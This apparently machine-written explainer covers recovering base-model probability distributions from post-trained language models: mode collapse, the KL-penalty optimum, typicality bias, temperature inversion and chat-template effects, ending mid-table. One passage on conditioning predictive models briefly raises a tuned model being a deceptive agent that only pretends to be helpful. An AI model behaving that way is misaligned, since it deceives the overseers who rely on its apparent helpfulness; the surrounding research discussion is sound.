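# Recovering base-model distributions from post-trained language models

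## Base models, post-training and what recovery would mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, and the result is a tuned model. A base model and the tuned models made from it form a lineage. A tuned model follows instructions far better than its base model, but it gives a narrower range of answers and assigns them different probabilities. Recovering the base distribution means getting the tuned model to produce outputs with the same probabilities the base model would give them in the same context. Proposed methods range from changing the prompt to editing the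 network's weights, and a method can easily make outputs more varied without matching the base model's probabilities.

### Prediction, sampling and the assistant

At each position in a text the network computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user sets at generation time. A sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 0.85. Their probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 at $T=1$, 0.85 and 0.15 at $T=0.5$, and 0.60 and 0.40 at $T=2$.

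Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If a context in the corpus continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.70. Assigning 0.95 to "yes" raises the average loss, because the loss on every "no" becomes much larger. This is the main reason to think that a base model's probabilities contain information beyond which token is most likely.

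A base model continues documents rather than answering questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of the base model GPT-3, and showed both models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests to explain things to a six-year-old, first gravity, then relativity, then the big bang. That is a sensible prediction if such requests usually appear in lists of exercises. InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon.

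*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers written by labelers. Labelers then ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI derived the reward for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from the rankings. Later recipes differ. OLMo 2, a fully open model line, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

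A tuned model also learns to read conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, whose role markers and special tokens show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A raw completion omits the template and gives the model plain text to continue, but the effects of post-training can still show. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts. The base models continued the text, while the tuned models tended to treat it as a task and answer questions in it, summarise it or rate it, so the experimenters had to add an instruction to continue.

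### Why a predictor is still useful

Most users are better off with the assistant, but the base distribution matters when one good answer is not enough. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model to write about an "evil empire", which may produce a disproportionate number of stories resembling Star Wars. Lack of variety is more clearly a problem in games where a predictable player loses. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found tuned models almost fully predictable in some states of rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek.

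Social scientists have a more demanding use called silicon sampling, in which a researcher describes a persona to a model, asks it a survey question, and treats each call as one respondent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 50 such calls to OpenAI's tuned model GPT-4o for each of 100 pairs of persona and question. In 57% of the pairs, all 50 calls returned the same answer, so a survey built this way has many fewer effective respondents than calls.

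Forecasting is another natural use, since a forecaster needs probabilities and not just the most likely outcome. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubt that prompting a predictive model with a document dated in the future produces a forecast by default. The GPT-3.5 models they tried seemed to write from a present-day standpoint and often classified news excerpts with later dates as inauthentic. Text that a model generates for a document dated 2050 may therefore be a prediction of what a present-day author would make up.

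The same work contains the safety case for keeping a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns the world into a training corpus through web pages, scraping and filtering. A prompt is then an observation that certain words appeared in the corpus, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced them. They propose choosing observations that make useful human work likely, such as a research group's report on a hard problem, and reading the text the model predicts. They tried a small version on a tuned model, text-davinci-003. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it produced text that claimed to present a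 full solution. The claim was empty, because the method can condition on a document that says the problem is solved but not on the problem being solved.

Hubinger and colleagues called conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. Their argument assumes that the model really is a predictor (they list a deceptive agent among the alternatives) and that it is predicting humans rather than other AI systems, whose outputs might be harmful. Post-training makes the second assumption hard to check. We can read a condition written in a prompt, but training with a reward for helpfulness puts the condition in the weights, and "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fit that reward equally well. However, Hubinger and colleagues don't regard lost variety as a safety problem in itself. A pretrained model spreads its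 probability widely enough to produce things no human would say, and a narrower model might predict humans more safely.

### Early reports of lost variety

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, is an early account of the narrowing. Mode collapse is when a tuned model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers. Asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote nearly the same reply each time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often gave individual tokens more than 99% probability. The older base model davinci gave many different replies. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight lean to 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

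Janus first blamed RLHF, then learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with it, and published a correction that did not retract the observations. A reply from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no pull towards 97. Readers then pointed out that both tuned models were built on code-davinci-002, not davinci, so part of the contrast Janus saw may have come from differences in pretraining.

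Later work fixed this by comparing models within one lineage. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, gave 15 pairs of base and tuned models the same request for a random integer, and in every pair the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. The narrowing on this task is well established even without the 2022 evidence.

### Three targets that writers conflate

"The original distribution" can mean the released base checkpoint, the word frequencies in the training corpus, or the distribution of human answers.

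"Recovery" refers to matching the base checkpoint, a particular file of weights. The checkpoint gives a definite probability for any continuation of any context, including contexts that no one has ever written, so the match can be measured. The pretraining loss pushes the checkpoint towards the corpus frequencies, which it only approximates. These frequencies are harder to use as a target because they don't exist for most contexts, which never occurred in the corpus, and few developers release the corpus anyway.

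Human answers are further from the base model's distribution, because a corpus records what people wrote and a scraper kept, whereas a survey records what a sample of people say when asked. Human answers can also be uneven when the question calls for a uniform choice. Ansari cites work by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Pooled with earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. A tuned model that says 7 too often is therefore a bad random number generator but perhaps not such a bad imitation of people. Many experiments instead compare the model's output with a distribution that the prompt requests, such as a fair coin. Success on that test is little evidence of matching any of the three targets.

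Recent base models are a less faithful record of human writing than early ones. Early models learned largely from human text, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes, but according to *SynthSentry* (2026), any large web crawl must now be treated as contaminated with model output to an unknown degree. Developers also add some machine text deliberately, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies how best to have models rephrase web text for pretraining. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002, which they consider the last model free of such data, to the uncontaminated steel made before nuclear testing.

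If a newer base model was trained on a lot of assistant prose, a model that matches it perfectly may partly reproduce another assistant's habits. Such training also weakens the hope of a model that predicts only human writing. How much this matters in practice is unclear. In the English part of the benchmark by Milička and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 reproduced human style best overall, ahead of davinci-002, although they can't rule out that it was trained on AI output.

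### Measuring distance, variety and calibration

Four quantities recur in the literature, and an example with two outcomes shows how they differ. In this example, a base model answers "yes" with probability 0.70 and "no" with probability 0.30, and its tuned version gives 0.95 and 0.05.

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Here it is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

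Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. From base to tuned it is 0.7 ln(0.70/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 0.32 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and from tuned to base it is about 0.20. If the tuned model never said "no", the first would be infinite and the second only 0.36. Hubinger and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain mode collapse. The pretraining loss corresponds to the direction that penalizes a model for missing anything humans say. Training on human approval is closer to the other direction, which penalizes a model for saying things humans wouldn't but lets it drop most of what they would.

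Entropy, $-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$, measures spread within a single distribution. The base model has an entropy of 0.61 nats and the tuned model 0.20, while a fair coin has 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome has which probability, so a model that said "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% would have the same entropy as the base model despite a TV distance of 0.40 from it. Entropy per token can also mislead over longer texts. A commenter on the reply to Janus recalled an over-trained model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, though its wording might have stayed quite unpredictable from token to token.

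Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often events happen. A model that gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days is calibrated on those days if it rains on about 70 of them. A perfect copy of a base model would also reproduce any poor calibration.

So more variety, a match to the base model and calibrated probabilities are separate achievements. In Ansari's figures for integers from 1 to 30, the base version of OLMo-2-7B has a TV distance of 0.063 from uniform, and the tuned version has a distance of 0.520. A method that made the tuned model's distribution exactly uniform would give more variety than the base model, but would still be 0.063 away from it. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B is 0.498 from uniform, so a uniform distribution would be a very poor recovery of it.

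### Levels of access

What one can attempt, and what one can check, depends on how much of the model is open.

| Access | What one can observe | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Samples, and frequencies estimated from them | Changing the prompt; verbalized sampling (asking in one call for several answers, each with a probability); raw completion and prefilling (writing the first words of the answer) where the interface accepts them |
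| Token probabilities | The next-token distribution, or its top few entries | Reading probabilities without sampling; arithmetic on logits, given full logits from every model involved |
| Weights | Exact probabilities at every position, and internal activations | Activation steering (adding a fixed vector to the activations); changes to the weights |

Estimates from sampled text alone are rough. Jang and colleagues used 200 calls per condition, and a sample of that size misses an outcome with a true probability of 1% about 13% of the time. Partial token probabilities help, but the reply to Janus could only put bounds on entropy because OpenAI's interface did not return every token's probability. Ansari had the model's weights, so he could score each integer without sampling. He multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops immediately afterwards, which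 took at most 200 short passes for the range 1 to 100.

Checking whether a recovered distribution matches the base model's also requires access to the base model, which outsiders lack for the best-known closed models. One reader of the reply noted that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 and that GPT-4's base model would apparently not be available either. Outside researchers can compare the outputs of a model like GPT-4o with survey data or a requested distribution, but they cannot measure recovery in the strict sense. The evidence on recovery therefore has to come mostly from open model families such as OLMo, Llama and Qwen.

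### Hidden or gone

One hypothesis is that post-training keeps the base distribution but hides it. Hubinger and colleagues propose a precise version, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, in which the tuned model is still a predictor but is conditioned on something particular. They consider it plausible but uncertain. If it is true, some change of context, decoding or weights should recover the rest of the distribution. *Mysteries of mode collapse* offers mild support, since the reasonable alternatives to text-davinci-002's most likely words usually still ranked near the top, though their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero.

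The rival hypothesis is that post-training overwrites the distribution, and that a tuned model asked for variety only imitates randomness, following a learned pattern of what varied answers look like. Ansari's pairs give this some support. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favours 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the tuned version puts 0.993 on 15 and almost nothing on 17. But this change doesn't show that the base distribution is lost, because even a thoroughly rearranged distribution can be recovered if one knows how it was rearranged.

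The hypotheses make different predictions about the base model's quirks. For the range 1 to 30, Ansari's base models typically return 1 and 30 about a third as often as the numbers in between, and his tuned models almost never return them. If the base distribution is hidden, a working recovery method should restore that one-third rate without being given it. If the distribution is gone, the method would more likely produce an even distribution that the base model never had. Whether it is hidden or gone could also depend on context, since Janus found the collapse most reliable on questions and instructions, the formats that post-training covers most heavily.

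## What post-training does to the probabilities, and when it can be inverted

Developers who post-train a model with reinforcement learning typically reward it for good answers and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, which in the simplest case is the base model. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, a short formula gives the tuned model's exact probabilities in terms of the reference model's. If the answers in question are also equally good, raising the temperature can reverse the formula and return the original distribution. Real tuned models probably fail to meet these conditions, for several reasons.

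### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model assigns to a whole answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ the probability under the model in training, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the model in training to the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a few lines of calculus. A small increase in $\pi(y)$ changes $J$ at the rate $r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)$. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving a little probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve $J$. Setting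 the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no other distribution does as well. He rewrites the objective as $J(\pi)=\beta\left[\ln Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$, and since a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

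The optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. With $\beta=0.5$, if one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$. Two answers with the same reward keep their original proportions, so if the base model gives one joke three times as often as another and the raters like both equally, the tuned model should do the same.

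Dymetman works out the case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, with the correct answers in their original proportions relative to one another. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how often the base model is right. To make 90% of answers correct, $\beta$ should be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

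*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward acts as a log-likelihood. Hubinger and colleagues use this result to discuss their RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They also favour the KL penalty because the conditions a developer wants to impose usually don't require maximising reward.

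### Typicality bias

If equally good answers keep their proportions, the formula doesn't explain why a tuned model tells the same joke over and over. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the reward itself favours typical text. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to read, so raters give higher marks to conventional answers. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of typicality and add it to the true quality of the answer:

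$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$$

Their version also has a noise term, which cancels because it doesn't depend on the answer. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the base probabilities. In Bayesian terms, the training counts the prior more than once. The sharpening increases with the raters' bias and as the penalty gets weaker. When many answers are equally good, only typicality separates them, and the most typical one gets most of the probability.

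To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher log-probability per token under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

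This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the bias causes mode collapse. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may well give the clearer one a higher probability, so some of the measured bias could reflect real differences in quality. Zhang and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected answers in four more datasets using five base models, which gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. Those comparisons didn't hold correctness fixed, and one of the datasets used GPT-4's ratings instead of people's.

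The size of $\gamma$ is a bigger uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For 200-token answers, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to only about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. $\gamma=5$ would then require a $\beta$ of about 0.0007 in the same reward units. They didn't measure $\beta$, so the test supports the sign of the effect but provides little evidence about its strength.

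### Reversing the formula with temperature

If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the same for all the answers under consideration, the tuned probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0^{\gamma}$, and taking the $\gamma$-th root recovers $\pi_0$. For a one-token answer, sampling at temperature $\gamma$ does this, because dividing logits by $T$ raises the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them.

If three one-token answers, A, B and C, have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\gamma=5$, the fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, which rescale to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Temperature 5 reverses this change exactly, even though the model looks badly collapsed. The table also shows the result of using the wrong temperature and a case where the rewards differ.

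| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tuned model, equal rewards, $\gamma=5$ | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| The same at temperature 3 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| The same at temperature 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The same at temperature 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Tuned model, B's true reward higher by $3\beta$ | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| The same at temperature 5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

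At temperature 10 the outputs are more varied than the base model's, so a measure of variety would rank that temperature above the correct one. Someone without access to the base model has no obvious way to tell which temperature is correct.

In the last two rows, raters also prefer B for its quality. Temperature $\gamma$ then gives $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/(\beta\gamma)}$, which weakens the reward but doesn't remove it, so B ends up more probable than A although the base model prefers A. Correcting for this requires knowing the reward of each answer, and developers of closed models don't publish their reward models. Even the reward model wouldn't be quite enough, because it mixes quality with typicality and one would still need $\beta$.

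If the rewards are equal, tuning only raises the base probabilities to a power, which preserves their order. The tuned model's most likely answer must then also be the base model's, and one can check this when the base model is available. Ansari's Qwen3-1.7B pair is a counterexample, because its most likely number moved from 17 to 15 in tuning. It is hard to see why anyone would reward 15 over 17, so neither typicality nor quality seems to explain the change. No temperature can reverse it, because temperature also preserves order.

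### Tempering tokens is not tempering answers

The formula is about whole answers, but the temperature setting acts on one token at a time. For answers longer than one token these are different operations. Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves this for the opposite problem, in which one wants to sharpen a base model by sampling from $p^{\alpha}$ over whole sequences (their $\alpha$ is just an exponent, unrelated to typicality). The weight that the sharpened distribution gives to a next token $x$ is

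$$p(x)^{\alpha}\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ runs over all the ways the text could continue after $x$. Token-level temperature uses only the first factor. The sum is larger when a few likely continuations follow $x$ than when many unlikely ones do, so sharpening whole answers favours tokens that lead somewhere predictable.

Sampling at a higher temperature can fail to recover the base model. Suppose a base model begins its answer with "a" 40% of the time, always followed by the same second token, and with "b" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely tokens. The four possible answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\gamma=2$ and equal rewards, the tuned model gives them probabilities 0.57, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, so it starts with "a" more often than with "b". Taking square roots of the whole-answer probabilities and renormalizing would restore the base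 model. Sampling each token at temperature 2 gives "a" a probability of 0.54 and leaves the second-token probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring the probability of "a" closer to 0.5 but never below it, so they never reach the base model's 0.4.

Token-level temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, by a constant that depends on the text so far, while tempering whole answers rescales them only once. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this difference to prove that the two agree only if the product of the per-step constants is the same for every answer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that matching the whole-sequence distribution at any step requires information about what follows each candidate token, which the next-token probabilities don't contain.

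With the model's weights, one can compute the probability of any given answer, so in principle one could draw many answers and reweight them, but this looks hard in practice. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing approximate samplers fail to sample the sharpened distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computation. Recovery needs an exponent below 1, which those samplers were not built for. I expect it to be no easier, because a flattened distribution gives more weight to answers that the tuned model almost never produces.

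High temperatures can also make a model sample mostly nonsense. Suppose the top token has probability 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens, most of them nonsense in this context. At temperature 5, the other tokens together outweigh the top token by about 2,300 to 1. In theory the formula avoids this, because training would have pushed tokens that were already improbable down to the fifth power of their base probabilities. But reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what the model actually samples, and it probably doesn't adjust tokens that are never sampled so precisely. Zhang and colleagues restrict their equal-reward argument to a set of meaningful answers, whereas a sampler draws from the whole vocabulary.

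### Training without the penalty, or short of the optimum

All of this assumes that the developer used a KL penalty and that training reached the optimum. Without a penalty, there is no single optimum to invert. If the reward is 1 for every correct answer, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives all of them in the base model's proportions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes that the solutions to this unpenalised problem include ones with all the probability on a single response. If training ends at such a solution, the tuned model's output probabilities are the same whether the base model gave that response 60% of the time or 6%, so the base model's probability can't be calculated from them. Dymetman cites recent work that recommends dropping the penalty when training on long chains of reasoning, so this problem is relevant to current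 models.

The KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a model avoids mode collapse either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty only opposes and developers must balance by careful tuning. Dymetman argues that a network that generates one token at a time can easily learn to repeat a single correct answer, but matching the base model's proportions over all correct answers requires coordinated changes at every branching point. For some tests of correctness, no such network can match them. When $\beta$ is small, a little extra correctness outweighs a large loss of variety, so training moves towards the distribution that is easy to represent.

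He illustrates this with a model small enough for exact calculation. The answers are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer is correct if its last token equals its first. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The model in training can look back only one token, so it can't compare the third token with the first. At $\beta=0.2$ it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at $\beta=0.1$ it puts 97% on just one of them. The ideal distribution would give about 49% to the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two, which the trained model rarely produces. With a very small $\beta$, the model ends up a TV distance of about 0.67 from that ideal, although a model with the same restriction could get within about 0.37.

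This is a toy example with 27 possible answers, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. However, he also found collapse at small $\beta$ when he removed the restriction so that the model could represent the ideal distribution exactly, which suggests that the outcome depends on the course of training as well as on its optimum.

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward or penalty, so there is no $\gamma$ to estimate. It trains the model to predict demonstration answers, and a model that did this perfectly would reproduce the distribution of the demonstrations, whatever base model it started from. Supervised tuning alone can still cause narrowing. Jang and colleagues found that the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, which its developers describe as having no RLHF stage, matched requested distributions much worse than its base model did.

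Many pipelines run supervised fine-tuning first and then use the resulting model as the reference for the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Even a perfect inversion of the reinforcement learning stage then gives only the supervised model, and recovering the base model would also require inverting the supervised fine-tuning.

### Gaps too large for the temperature setting

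Even where raising the temperature is the right operation, the temperature needed may be far outside the allowed range. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and read the logits of the top two tokens. The gap was more than 14 nats. For two options, the log of the probability ratio is the gap divided by the temperature, so a 70/30 split requires

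$$T=\frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}\approx\frac{14}{0.85}\approx 17$$

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. The second option would appear only about once in 1,100 calls at that temperature, and about once in 1.2 million at temperature 1. Someone who sees only sampled text would have no estimate of the gap between the two options.

The temperature limit of 2 applies to the sampler, and one can get around it for short answers. Jang and colleagues calculated the gap from the token probabilities that the interface returns, and anyone with the same access can apply a temperature of 17 to those probabilities on their own computer. But it is hard to know which temperature to apply, because the gap varies between prompts. The other prompts in the study produced gaps from 3.75 nats to more than 16, and by the same calculation the required temperature ranges from about 7 to more than 56.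 For a target that splits its probability equally between two options, the gap was 9.2 nats, and no finite temperature can close it. The gap also depends heavily on wording. Adding the 70/30 instruction to the two-option prompt widened it from 6.5 nats to 14.75.

These targets came from the prompt, not a base model, so the figures aren't direct evidence against a single $\gamma$. But they show that a temperature that fixes one prompt can't be expected to fix another. Within the range the interface allows, temperature has very little effect. When Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with human survey responses on 13 opinion questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the mean TV distance only from 0.479 to 0.463.

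### Answers that merge other answers

Post-training also changes what a single answer contains. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version. They drew five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on contested topics and had GPT-4 classify the stance of each answer. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no". The chat model shifted markedly towards answers that presented both sides, and its stance varied less from one sample to the next. Llama 2 is now an old model, but the effect is easy to recognise in newer assistants.

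The chat model's answers were also much longer, and they covered much of what the base model had spread over several answers. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for useful content in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. They found little, since the base model's answers with the most missing content tended to get low helpfulness ratings. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where variety appears across samples, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

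Adjusting the temperature can't undo this kind of change. If the base model says "yes" 70% of the time and the chat model nearly always writes a balanced essay, a higher temperature mainly produces differently worded balanced essays, and the differences between them don't reflect the 70% figure. The equal-reward inversion doesn't apply because raters prefer the balanced answer for its quality, which makes the rewards unequal.

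Lake and colleagues also tried to get chat-style answers out of base models by prompting alone. They gave the Llama 2 base model examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer it was meant to imitate. On the open-ended questions, its closest attempts overlapped with the chat model's answers about as much as those answers overlapped with each other (0.33 against 0.34 on a measure of shared words). This fits the idea that tuning reweights answers the base model could already give, although the summaries supplied much of the content. But the experiment went from base to tuned, so it doesn't imply that some prompt makes the chat model reproduce the base model's probabilities.

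## Prompting without the chat format

The simplest way to look for the base distribution is raw completion, which leaves out the chat template. Tuned models' outputs usually become more varied this way. But when a tuned model and its base model continue the same text, the tuned model still produces a narrower range of continuations. Some of what tuned models write without a template probably also comes from post-training.

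### One request in four formats

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, sent the same request to tuned models in four formats. The request was "Please write a news about a random topic." For Llama models, the formats were:

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full template | A marker that opens the text, the word "user" between two header markers, the request, a marker that ends the turn, and the word "assistant" between two header markers |
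| Fake template | The same layout with made-up strings in place of the real markers |
| Plain role labels | The word "user" and a colon, the request, then the word "assistant" and a colon |
| Bare request | The request alone |

The full template can also contain instructions. For Qwen models, it included a system message telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant, so removing the template also removed that message.

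Another option is to write the beginning of a document that the desired output would continue. Peeperkorn and colleagues did this with the words "Writing prompt:", a premise for a story, and then "The story is as follows:". This suits base models better than a bare request, which they may continue with more requests. GPT-3 did that when OpenAI asked it about the moon landing.

The template has a strong effect because the network learns what its markers mean almost entirely from post-training. Developers reserve the markers for conversations, so ordinary web text almost never contains them. In post-training, the marker that opens the assistant's turn always comes just before an assistant's answer. Supervised fine-tuning usually computes its loss only on those answers, so it directly trains the predictions that follow the marker and not predictions in the middle of a novel or a forum thread.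 But all contexts share the same weights, so the changes spread to other kinds of text, and a raw completion doesn't recover the base distribution perfectly.

Plain role labels are a weaker cue. They can also affect a base model, because pretraining corpora contain chatbot transcripts, which make an assistant's reply a likely continuation of "assistant:". Some narrowing with plain labels could therefore occur even if recovery were perfect.

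### How much variety the template removes

In one test, Yun and colleagues generated 1,024 news headlines with the instruction "Please generate a random news". The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the full chat template, but were spread over sports, health, politics and other topics with the instruction alone.

They then compared the two formats on five tuned models and nine tasks, including answering everyday questions, continuing stories and recommending books. On six of the tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts and used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The bare request gave more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one story task, the diversity score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 with the bare request. Two of the four exceptions came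 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on news and books.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Yun and colleagues' diversity formula for the three open-ended tasks (news, travel and books) can't give a score above 1, but many of their reported scores for travel and books are above 3.

The other two formats help separate the effect of the special tokens from that of the conversational layout. The fake template produced only slightly more diverse outputs than the real one. Outputs with plain role labels were more diverse, but still much less so than with the bare request. The network apparently generalises from the markers it saw in training to anything that looks like a conversation.

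Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same instruction data with and without the chat template. If tuning only tied narrow answers to the training format, the two models should be about equally narrow when each is prompted in its own format. On two of the three story tasks, their diversity scores were close (0.40 without the template against 0.36 with it, and 0.39 against 0.38). On the third story task and all three question and commonsense tasks, the model tuned without the template was clearly more diverse, with the largest difference on a set of factual questions (0.72 against 0.50). Association with the training format therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Another part may be that a request without the template resembles pretraining text, so the network keeps relying on what it learned in pretraining even after tuning.

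Other ways to increase variety work less well while the template is in place. Raising the temperature made answers more diverse in both formats, but much less so with the template. Asking for creativity inside the template gave mixed results with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On story prompts, it raised the score only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the bare request. For travel recommendations, the answers were more diverse than with the bare request, but for book recommendations they were less diverse than with the template alone.

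### Variety and the base model's behaviour

None of these diversity comparisons includes a base model, so they show that variety rises but not that the outputs get closer to the base distribution. Some of the variety may come from the model no longer doing the task, since a model that continues a request with another request or a forum reply will cover more topics. Yun and colleagues also found that quality was lower without the full template. They drew up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions and had a reward model pick the best, and the full template consistently beat the bare request.

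They did include the base model when they measured accuracy on six benchmarks. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B before tuning and for the version they tuned with the full template, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned, full template | Tuned, bare request |
|---|---|---|---|
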